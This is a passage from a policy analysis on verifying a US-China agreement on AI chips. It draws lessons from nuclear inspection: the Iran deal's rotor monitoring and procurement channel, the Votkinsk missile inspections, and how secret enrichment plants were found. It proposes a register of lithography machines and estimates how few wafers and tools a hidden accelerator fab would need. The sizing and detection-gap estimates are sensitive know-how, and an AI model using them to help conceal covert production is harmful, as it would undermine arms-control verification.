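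Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is a prominent critic of the nuclear comparison. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology that many firms develop for ordinary uses, more like electricity than a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers have no comparable test to show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

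These objections are strong against a body that judges AI models but weaker against one that inspects chip factories, because wafers and dies are physical objects that inspectors can count. The inspectors would not need to decide whether any model was dangerous, but they would still need an agreed definition of an accelerator.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), an article from Uppsala University, identifies two practical problems that would also affect chip inspection. The first is that inspection rules could become outdated quickly, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the rules of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work. The second is recruitment. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the article estimates that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000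 to $3 million. Most chip engineers earn much less than that, so a fab inspectorate would find it easier to recruit than one that examined AI models.

Wasil's own doubts are political. The atomic bombings of 1945 gave governments a shared idea of the danger before they founded the IAEA, but experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Inspectors also depend on powerful governments to act on their reports. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found Syria in breach, it could suspend Syria's privileges, but Russia's support shielded the country from tougher measures at the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the OPCW had not opened an official investigation at the time of Wasil's article.

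Andersson Sundén and colleagues agree that states rarely demand a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful friend. They propose a new organisation, separate from the IAEA, in which unusual data would automatically trigger an inspection. A chip agreement might require one when a country receives far more high-bandwidth memory than its declared accelerators could use. Smaller states would then not have to accuse China or the United States, but the rule would not force either country to admit inspectors.

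### Rivals inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance with their nuclear arms treaties without the IAEA. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The Votkinsk plant was still allowed to make another missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The American inspectors had to tell permitted products from forbidden ones, as inspectors would in a fab that makes both phone processors and AI accelerators.

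Missiles are easier to watch than chips, however. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage, whereas any lorry leaving a fab could be carrying accelerator dies. Gate inspectors at a fab would also have to deal with the secrecy of customers' designs.

Satellites and other intelligence did the rest of the work. Diplomats call these "national technical means", and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that:

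- bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time
- multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for bilateral ones
- all ten promises not to interfere with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, came from bilateral treaties
- institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other

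The finding about non-interference should be treated with some caution. Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is multilateral but has never entered into force, so the count may have excluded it. The figures also show what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. During the Cold War, only two countries had satellites good enough for such promises to matter much.

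Relying on intelligence has a clear advantage for the United States and China, because neither has to trust an international body or admit inspectors. But intelligence cannot show what a fab is printing on its wafers, and an accuser may be unable to publish the evidence without revealing how it was obtained. The IAEA could press its case against North Korea partly because it had its own samples.

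Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their draft agreement, American and Chinese intelligence services each run their own checks alongside a joint technical body, which gives them the information it collects. This should reassure both governments that nobody is hiding evidence from them. But TSMC and SK Hynix would have good reason to object if their production records went to two intelligence services, even if the agreement promised to protect commercial secrets.

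### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China had accepted any form of chip inspection by late November 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to use it to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

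Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. In his speech there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

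Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He mentioned no way of checking this, and it is hard to think of one. That same week, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent and Trump both spoke of managing the dangers of AI, but American policy relies on denying China chips rather than inspecting the ones it makes.

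### Could a reciprocal bargain work?

In a reciprocal bargain, the United States and China would accept the same inspections as everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would verify each other's enforcement, and warn that sovereignty and commercial objections may be a bigger obstacle than technology.

Inspection would let the United States see inside SMIC. China would learn how many accelerators American companies were getting and might also win looser export controls, though these may be starting to matter less to it. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. He also thought that China was probably many years behind. If he is right on both counts, looser controls will matter less to China later than they do now, but Washington will feel little urgency to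 offer them.

The risks would be unequal too. Inspectors would see more advanced processes in an American or Taiwanese fab than in a Chinese one, so the side that is ahead would reveal more secrets in the same number of visits. Managed access and neutral inspectors could reduce this difference.

Smaller chip-producing countries could press for equal treatment by refusing to open their factories until the United States and China opened theirs. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan were important enough industrially that the United States found it worthwhile to offer inspection of its own civilian nuclear plants. Today Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each host a company that accelerator production can hardly do without. But all three rely on American protection, which limits how hard they can push.

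A reciprocal bargain is possible in principle, and the Votkinsk inspections show that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at the gates of a weapons factory. But those governments had first agreed to give up the missiles concerned. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limit to chips or computing power, so inspectors would have nothing to verify. A more realistic start would be for both to report trade in high-bandwidth memory and chip-making machines, much as China offered to report nuclear trade to the IAEA in 1991. Each government could then compare the other's reports with its own companies' sales records before either had to agree to a visit.

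## Monitoring the equipment: centrifuge parts and lithography machines

Washington and Beijing would learn from trade reports how many chip-making machines had crossed a border, but not where the machines went next or how their owners used them. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with centrifuges, and in Iran, from 2016, they addressed it by tracking individual parts from the workshop to the enrichment hall.

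### From material to machines

Uranium accounts and air sampling could both miss a secret centrifuge plant, but its owner would still have to make or buy the centrifuges.

A hidden enrichment plant would need enough centrifuges to be noticeable. Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units. Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity at 90 per cent enrichment takes about 5,400 units, if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, produces roughly one unit a year, and the newer IR-6 perhaps six. The plant would therefore need about 5,400 IR-1s or 900 IR-6s to produce enough for a bomb in a year.

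Every centrifuge contains a rotor made of one or more thin-walled tubes that spin at very high speed. In many designs, flexible rings called bellows join the tubes. These parts are hard to make and have few other uses. If inspectors know to within a few dozen how many of them a country has, the country cannot secretly set aside enough for 900 machines.

### How Iran obtained centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. When he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan used this knowledge to build an enrichment plant, and Khan's suppliers and middlemen later began selling to other governments.

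In 1987 the network sold Iran drawings and sample parts for the P-1, a Pakistani centrifuge based on an early Dutch design. In the mid-1990s Iran bought parts for about 500 P-1s and drawings of the better P-2. Iranian engineers then learned to make the parts themselves, and Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is essentially a P-1. Iran hid these purchases from the IAEA until 2003.

The network also supplied North Korea and Libya. It had parts made in Malaysia and Turkey, among other places, and shipped many of them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

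The network got around exporting countries' control lists by ordering from small firms in countries with weak controls and by misdescribing what the parts were for. Once Iran could make rotors at home, even perfect export reports would not have included the rotors it made.

### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and closer inspection, and the others agreed to lift most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

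The deal, which the UN Security Council (2016) published with its Resolution 2231, let Iran run at most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, to no more than 3.67 per cent, and hold at most 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. It had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and rebuild its Arak reactor so that it would not make weapons-grade plutonium. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran would have needed at least a year under these limits to make enough material for a bomb if it broke the deal.

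Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, before its parliament had ratified it. The deal added measures that no other country had accepted in this form.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all of it, home-produced or imported, until it reached a conversion plant | 25 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | A count of every one, and continuous monitoring of the machines that make them | 20 years |
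| Stored centrifuges | Continuous monitoring to show that they left storage only to replace broken ones | 15 years |
| Natanz | Daily visits if the IAEA asked for them | 15 years |
| Disputed access | A time limit of 24 days | 15 years |
| Imports of nuclear equipment | Approval through a single procurement channel | 10 years |

Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory of its rotors and report every change. Inspectors could number each tube and bellows, including those inside working centrifuges. Iran also had to declare its flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin tubes, its filament-winding machines, which wrap carbon fibre, and the mandrels on which these machines shape the parts.

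The deal also limited production. Iran could start making IR-6 machines at the end of the eighth year, at up to 200 a year, but could not fit them with rotors until after the tenth. At that rate, a secret plant with 900 IR-6s would have taken four and a half years of Iran's entire permitted IR-6 output.

Such a plant would also have needed about six tonnes of natural uranium. The deal's monitoring of ore concentrate, which ordinary safeguards do not fully cover, made it harder to divert that much in secret. Iran would have had to evade separate counts of rotors and uranium to build a hidden plant.

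#### The procurement channel

Any state that wanted to sell Iran an item on the international nuclear export lists had to send a proposal to a working group of the six powers and Iran. The lists cover specialised nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The proposal named the buyer, the intended use and the place of use. If nobody objected within 30 working days, the group recommended approval to the Security Council. An objection usually blocked the sale, because the deal's Joint Commission then had to approve the proposal by consensus.

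After delivery, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran meant to use the specialised nuclear items, and the exporting state could check on the dual-use goods. Anyone who sold outside the procurement channel was in breach whatever they were selling, so inspectors did not have to prove that a shipment was meant for a weapon. This did not stop smuggling, but it made any unapproved shipment suspicious. The channel's weakness was its short life. It was due to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, while the rotor monitoring was due to continue for about another decade.

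#### The 24-day clock

The access rules applied when the IAEA suspected undeclared work at a place that Iran had not declared. The agency first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification, for which the deal set no deadline. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could ask to visit, and the clock started:

- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request to agree on access or on another way to settle the question.
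- If they failed, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on what Iran should do.
- Iran then had 3 days to do it.

The commission's eight members were the six powers, the EU and Iran. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the EU and the three European governments could overrule Iran, China and Russia together. A comprehensive safeguards agreement has no such deadline, and North Korea exploited that in 1993.

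Critics of the deal objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site, but whether it was depends on what was there. In 2003 inspectors found enriched uranium particles in a Tehran workshop that Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples. A workshop that had only assembled centrifuges would leave no uranium behind, and a few lorries could remove its stock. The 24-day limit therefore protected better against hidden enrichment than against the hidden centrifuge manufacture that came before it.

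If a party reported serious non-performance to the Security Council, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Iran ended the rotor monitoring in February 2021, fifteen years early.

### What a lithography register would contain

A lithography machine is to a chip fab roughly what a centrifuge is to an enrichment plant. The finest lines that it can print in one exposure follow from a short formula:

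half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ depends on the process and rarely falls much below 0.28. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lets them print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and reach about 14 nanometres, even with an aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k₁ of 0.35.

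A fab without EUV can make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. The extra steps cause more alignment errors and lower yields, according to an analyst in Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, but the method works. A register would therefore have to cover immersion DUV machines as well as EUV.

Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chip-making machines. A register on the Iranian pattern would go further and follow each machine for as long as it exists. It would list:

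- the serial number, owner and location of each machine, including any in storage
- every move, resale and scrapping, confirmed by whoever received the machine or its parts
- deliveries of light sources, lenses and mirrors
- service visits, with the machine's own count of the wafers it has exposed

Servicing is the most useful way to monitor lithography machines, and centrifuge rotors have no equivalent. The machines need regular maintenance, much of it from the manufacturer's engineers, who can see whether a machine is where its owner says it is and how heavily it has been used. Owners have a reason to let these engineers in, because yields fall within 12 to 18 months without servicing, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Orders for spare parts would also warn inspectors if a fab bought parts for more machines than it had registered.

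The 24-day limit works better for these machines than for wafers. A hidden batch of wafers can be removed by lorry in an hour or two, but a lithography machine has to be dismantled before it is moved, and getting it to print accurately again takes weeks or months.

Shipments of high-bandwidth memory remain a second check, though a weaker one if Chinese memory makers can meet their country's demand.

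### Few suppliers

Khan's network could spread its orders across several countries because a P-1 centrifuge has only about a hundred parts, and capable engineering firms could make most of them. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The finished machine weighs about 180 tonnes.

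ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It also has 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews. Japan's Nikon makes most of the rest. Sales records from these two companies would therefore give inspectors a nearly complete list of the machines sold so far, even if some owners didn't declare theirs. The IAEA never had such a list for centrifuges, and for Iran's rotors it had to start from Iran's own inventory.

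Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the concentrated supply chain makes new chip production much easier to track than chips already sold. He adds that a more scattered supply chain would make tracking substantially harder, and that governments would find the change difficult to reverse.

A company's own list is still not independent. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, pressed ASML over claims that an EUV machine or related equipment might have reached China. ASML answered that it tracks every EUV machine it has shipped and that none has ever been in China. Inspectors with access to the list could settle such a dispute by visiting the machines, which probably number only a few hundred.

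### China's efforts to do without ASML

Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the team finished it in early 2025 and that it fills almost a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

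The project resembles Khan's in some ways. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and it took parts from used ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at auction. A register that listed only new machines would have missed this trade, so a register also needs to record resale and scrapping.

Other specialists expect a Chinese EUV machine to take much longer. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that UBS analysts expect no viable one within ten years. They put China about where ASML was in 2004, some fifteen years before chipmakers used EUV in volume.

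In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source. Its output was 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, compared with several hundred watts in ASML's machines. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that such announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

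China is further along with immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun mass-producing them, but that its machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The Information put expected output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 (Euronext, 2026). Some critical parts still came from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers were holding back output, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of The Information's report.

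In June the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not reach commercial scale in immersion DUV until the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing are not enough to refute the forecast, but UBS expects volume production within two to five years.

Two other projects would avoid the need for EUV. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits and says it will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Jacobs notes in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines* that the company has published no independent performance data and that stacked circuits trap heat. The Shanghai start-up Yuanjiwei opened a pilot line in July 2026 for two-dimensional semiconductors, which replace silicon with materials a few atoms thick. It hopes to make chips equivalent to 5 nanometres by 2029 (Jiang 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production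 line pilot for 2D chips*).

| Project | Reported or promised | Demonstrated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Makes EUV light; working chips in 2028 or 2030 | Nothing; the laboratory is secret |
| Langdao Silex light source | Commercial use in three to five years | A prototype of one component |
| Aishengna immersion DUV | About 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | No delivery that a buyer has confirmed |
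| Huawei stacking | 1.4-nanometre density by 2031 | No independent performance data |
| Yuanjiwei pilot line | 5-nanometre equivalent by 2029 | A pilot line, but no comparable chip |
| SMIC with imported machines | Not applicable | Advanced chips on sale in Huawei phones |

Only the equipment in the last row has produced advanced chips that outsiders could buy and examine. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC manufactured, was the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025. According to Kwang and Lee, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old top Android phone. For now, a register of imported machines would therefore cover nearly all of China's ability to make accelerators.

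Huawei's stacking would not change this much. Two layers of circuits need about twice as many exposures as one, so immersion machines would become more valuable. Stacking would, however, undermine any rule based on how fine a chip's lines are. Two-dimensional chips could be a bigger problem, because if older machines could one day print useful accelerators in new materials, an exemption for old production lines would become a loophole, and negotiators would have to review it regularly.

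### When a country builds its own machines

Every machine Aishengna delivers weakens the register, because no foreign company has a record of it. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Reporters learned its name from one source, then found in company records that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, another lithography firm. China could declare Aishengna's output, but inspectors would have little to check the declaration against.

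A register that missed only two or three lithography machines could miss hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Suppose that one Chinese immersion machine exposes an average of 100 wafers an hour, day and night, and that an advanced wafer needs 40 exposures. The machine could then handle about 22,000 wafers a year. With 60 large dies on each wafer and a yield of 30 per cent, it could produce roughly 400,000 working dies a year. This is an upper limit, because a fab needs many other machines too.

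The 2015 Iran nuclear deal addressed home-made centrifuge rotors by monitoring the machines that shape them. The equivalent for lithography would be to put inspectors at Aishengna's assembly plant and at the factories that make its lenses and lasers, which only China could allow. If China refused, Japan could still report which critical parts it sells to Chinese lithography companies. These reports would give a rough upper limit on how many machines those companies could build, until Chinese suppliers replaced the Japanese ones.

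Even a complete register would show where a machine is and how many wafers it has exposed, but not whether those wafers carried phone processors or accelerators. Inspectors would still have to examine the wafers or the chip designs to find that out.

### Machines already in place

Lithography machines can run for decades, so those already in China will matter long after any new export ban. The US House Select Committee on the CCP reports in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that Chinese firms have been buying immersion machines aggressively. The number now in China is uncertain. IO+ gives 300 installed systems, and other published counts are several times higher, possibly because they include older types. ASML's sales records could settle the number, but they would not show where each machine is today.

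The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to five Chinese companies, including SMIC, and the servicing of those they already have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt the same rules. Tom's Hardware expects the servicing ban to have a direct effect, because China currently makes all its advanced chips on imported ASML machines. The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November, citing its sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML.

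A servicing ban would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips for a time, but it would also make a register of lithography machines harder to keep. ASML's engineers would no longer visit the fabs, so nobody outside China would see where the machines were or how much they were printing. Chinese chipmakers would also have another reason to buy from Aishengna, whose machines no foreign company can count. If the United States wanted an inspection agreement later, it would be better off making servicing conditional on registration than ending it.

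## Finding a plant that nobody has declared

If a factory's lithography machines were never registered, inspectors have to find the building itself or somebody who knows about it. Iran and North Korea have both hidden uranium enrichment plants since 2000. In the four best-documented cases, the IAEA learned of the plant from an outside source.

### Natanz and Fordow

In 2001 Iran began building two enrichment plants at Natanz, in the desert south of Tehran. One was a pilot plant. The other has two underground halls, each about 160 by 170 metres according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. Lewis (2007), writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk, set out how the news emerged:

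- Late 2001: American intelligence agencies began to suspect a secret enrichment plant, based on satellite pictures and records of Iran's purchases.
- Mid-2002: the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates.
- August 2002: an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference but described it as a fuel factory.
- December 2002: Corey Hinderstein, of a Washington research group, was the first to identify it publicly as a centrifuge plant.

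The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, had planned to visit Iran in October 2002. According to the IAEA's report, he went in February 2003, and Iran then declared both plants to the agency for the first time. An American official told Arms Control Today (2003) that ElBaradei saw about 164 centrifuges running in the pilot plant and parts for about 1,000 more.

The larger plant started work in February 2007, four and a half years after the press conference. Iran eventually installed more than 18,400 centrifuges there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* (2025). The excavation for a plant that size is hard to hide from satellites.

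Iran's centrifuge programme had stayed secret much longer, ever since Iran bought its first drawings in 1987. American intelligence may have known about some of it. Lewis (2006) cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, who wrote that American agents recruited Urs Tinner, a member of Khan's network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify the network's customers. Intelligence agencies do not always pass on what they learn, partly because that can expose a source.

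Iran could also argue that Natanz was secret but not illegal. It had not accepted the IAEA board's 1992 call for earlier reports, so the old 180-day deadline still applied. Iran accepted the earlier deadline in February 2003, then announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that Iran could not make that change on its own.

The same argument came up over Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the location and said Iran had been hiding it for years. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site, and Iran probably sent the letter because it had found out that they knew.

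Inspectors visited Fordow that October and found an unfinished plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran said it had decided to build there in 2007, but satellite pictures showed work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The public therefore knew nothing about the plant for two to seven years, depending on the starting date.

Fordow's size made Iran's explanation hard to believe. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) states that a large power reactor needs about 110,000 separative work units a year. Three thousand IR-1 centrifuges would supply about 3,000 units a year. That is far too little for a power station but more than enough for one bomb a year if the plant starts with uranium already enriched to reactor level at Natanz.

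### North Korea's enrichment halls

In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they knew it was trying to enrich uranium. Much of their evidence came from its purchases. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* mentions 150 tons of high-strength aluminium tubes bought from a Russian trader and a further 22-ton shipment that was blocked in April 2003. In 2008 North Korea tried to prove the tubes were unrelated to enrichment by letting Americans examine them, but the Americans found traces of enriched uranium on them.

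The purchases showed that North Korea had a programme but not where it was. American intelligence had been watching an underground site at Hagap since 1996. Analysts variously suspected it was a reactor, a reprocessing plant or an explosives test site. A later assessment quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014) suggested it was only an archive for the ruling party.

North Korea itself revealed its first known enrichment plant. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges in a building at Yongbyon that had been part of the fuel factory. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009, so it had fitted out the plant in about nineteen months. No government had announced the plant before Hecker's visit. According to Arms Control Wonk, North Korea built it so fast that most specialists assumed it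 had built one before.

The most likely candidate is Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. The 2018 article *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* describes a main hall of 50 by 110 metres inside a kilometre-long wall, a kilometre from a main road. It reports that American intelligence had watched the site for more than a decade before the public heard of it. Some independent analysts doubted that Kangson was an enrichment plant, and the IAEA, which had no inspectors in the country, was cautious for several years.

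In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, in a hall analysts matched to Kangson. By June 2025 the IAEA's director general was calling Kangson an enrichment plant. He also reported a new building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features similar to Kangson's.

Kangson shows how long a plant can run without any outsider entering it. The known cases are also a biased sample because they exclude any plant that was never found.

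### Why a centrifuge plant gives off so little

Early enrichment plants were easy to find. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, employed about 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Scott Kemp, a physicist who studies the detection of secret nuclear work, makes this comparison in a passage reproduced on the blog page *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). By contrast, a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

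Habib gives similar figures for such a plant: about 1,000 Pakistani P-2 centrifuges, 200 kilowatts and 500 square metres. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, because the plant has no distinctive shape and gives off very little heat.

A centrifuge plant also releases almost no uranium. The gas in the pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in rather than gas leaking out. Kemp (2010), in *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions*, reported that the typical release at the British enrichment site at Capenhurst was 0.015 grams of uranium per thousand separative work units. At that rate, a plant doing 5,400 units a year, enough for one bomb, would release less than a tenth of a gram a year. Kemp warned against generalising from one site, and a badly run plant might leak much more.

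Habib studied a different trace, the magnetic field of the centrifuge motors. He checked his model on a small fan motor, and the measurements agreed well with it. He then calculated that 1,000 unshielded centrifuges should be detectable from one to two kilometres away, but only from about 100 metres if each motor had an ordinary metal casing. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so better instruments would not extend the range much.

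The IAEA asked whether sampling the air over a whole region would work better. A study by several member states, completed in 1999, assumed a secret plant making 25 kg of high enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium a year, somewhere in an area of hundreds of thousands of square kilometres. According to Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski's *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, the study found that air sampling was the most promising method, but this result depended heavily on guesses about how much material a secret plant releases. The study therefore recommended a small field trial first.

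Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking for the conversion plant that makes uranium hexafluoride gas for the centrifuges, because it runs at higher pressure than the centrifuge plant and leaks more. In damp air the gas turns into particles of uranyl fluoride, a compound with no natural source, so ordinary uranium in the dust would not hide it. Kemp estimated that a plant supplying one bomb a year would release about 10 grams of gas a day. In a simulation with real weather data, a laboratory that could pick out one part per billion of uranyl fluoride in city dust would detect the release 200 to 300 km away.

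Kemp's later measurements weakened this proposal. The 2008 estimate was based on a 1960s American plant that lost about 240 grams of uranium per tonne. In the 2010 paper, an American plant that Kemp calls notoriously leaky lost about 16 grams per tonne, and a Canadian one lost less than 4. At 16 grams per tonne, the air 200 km away would contain about 0.07 parts per billion, too little for most of the methods Kemp had considered to detect.

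*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) concludes that no country or agency had deployed a robust system for detecting secret plants from their traces in the environment. Kemp blames high costs, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the size of the signals and the ease of countermeasures, and expects long-term verification to depend on other methods.

Inspectors look for the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium because weapon assembly is even harder to detect. Kemp told MIT News that a country with enough of either material could assemble a weapon in an office building or "even in a big kitchen".

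### How many wafers a hidden fab would need

The size of a hidden chip factory depends first on how many wafers it has to process. The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

gross dies = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a large die of 800 square millimetres, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 64 dies.

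If half the dies on a wafer work, each wafer supplies 32 good ones. To make 100,000 single-die accelerators a year, a secret programme would need about 3,100 wafers a year, or 60 a week. TSMC can process about 17 million a year, more than 5,000 times as many. The number of wafers needed depends on the yield and the chip design. Nvidia's H100 has one large die, its later Blackwell chips have two, and other designs could use more.

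| Yield | Wafers a year with one die per accelerator | With two dies | With four dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 7,800 | 15,600 | 31,300 |
| 50 per cent | 3,100 | 6,300 | 12,500 |
| 80 per cent | 2,000 | 3,900 | 7,800 |

A hidden fab would probably start near the top row, since it could not ask its equipment suppliers for help. The yield also depends on the size of the die. A simple model that chip engineers use is

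yield = e^(−A × D)

where D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.25, a die of 8 square centimetres has a yield of about 14 per cent, and a wafer gives about nine good ones. Suppose the designer splits the same circuits into four dies of 2 square centimetres. The yield rises to 61 per cent, and one wafer gives about 186 good small dies, enough for 46 accelerators. The real gain is smaller, because some packages fail when the pieces are joined and the links between them take up space.

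Inspectors therefore should not assume that a fab with a poor process cannot produce a useful output. Even in the worst case in the table, the fab would need only about 2,600 wafers a month, a small fraction of what a commercial fab handles.

### The smallest complete set of tools

At these volumes the machines matter more than the wafers. The immersion lithography machine from the earlier example could handle about 22,000 wafers a year at 40 exposures each. A fab that needed 3,100 would use it about one day in seven. The fab would have to make around 700,000 single-die accelerators a year to keep the machine fully busy.

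A fab that needs only a seventh of a machine's capacity must still buy the whole machine, however, and it needs many other kinds as well. Separate machines etch the patterns, deposit thin films, implant atoms, polish, clean and heat the wafers, and measure the results. Some steps need their own machines because copper or other metals would contaminate the transistors.

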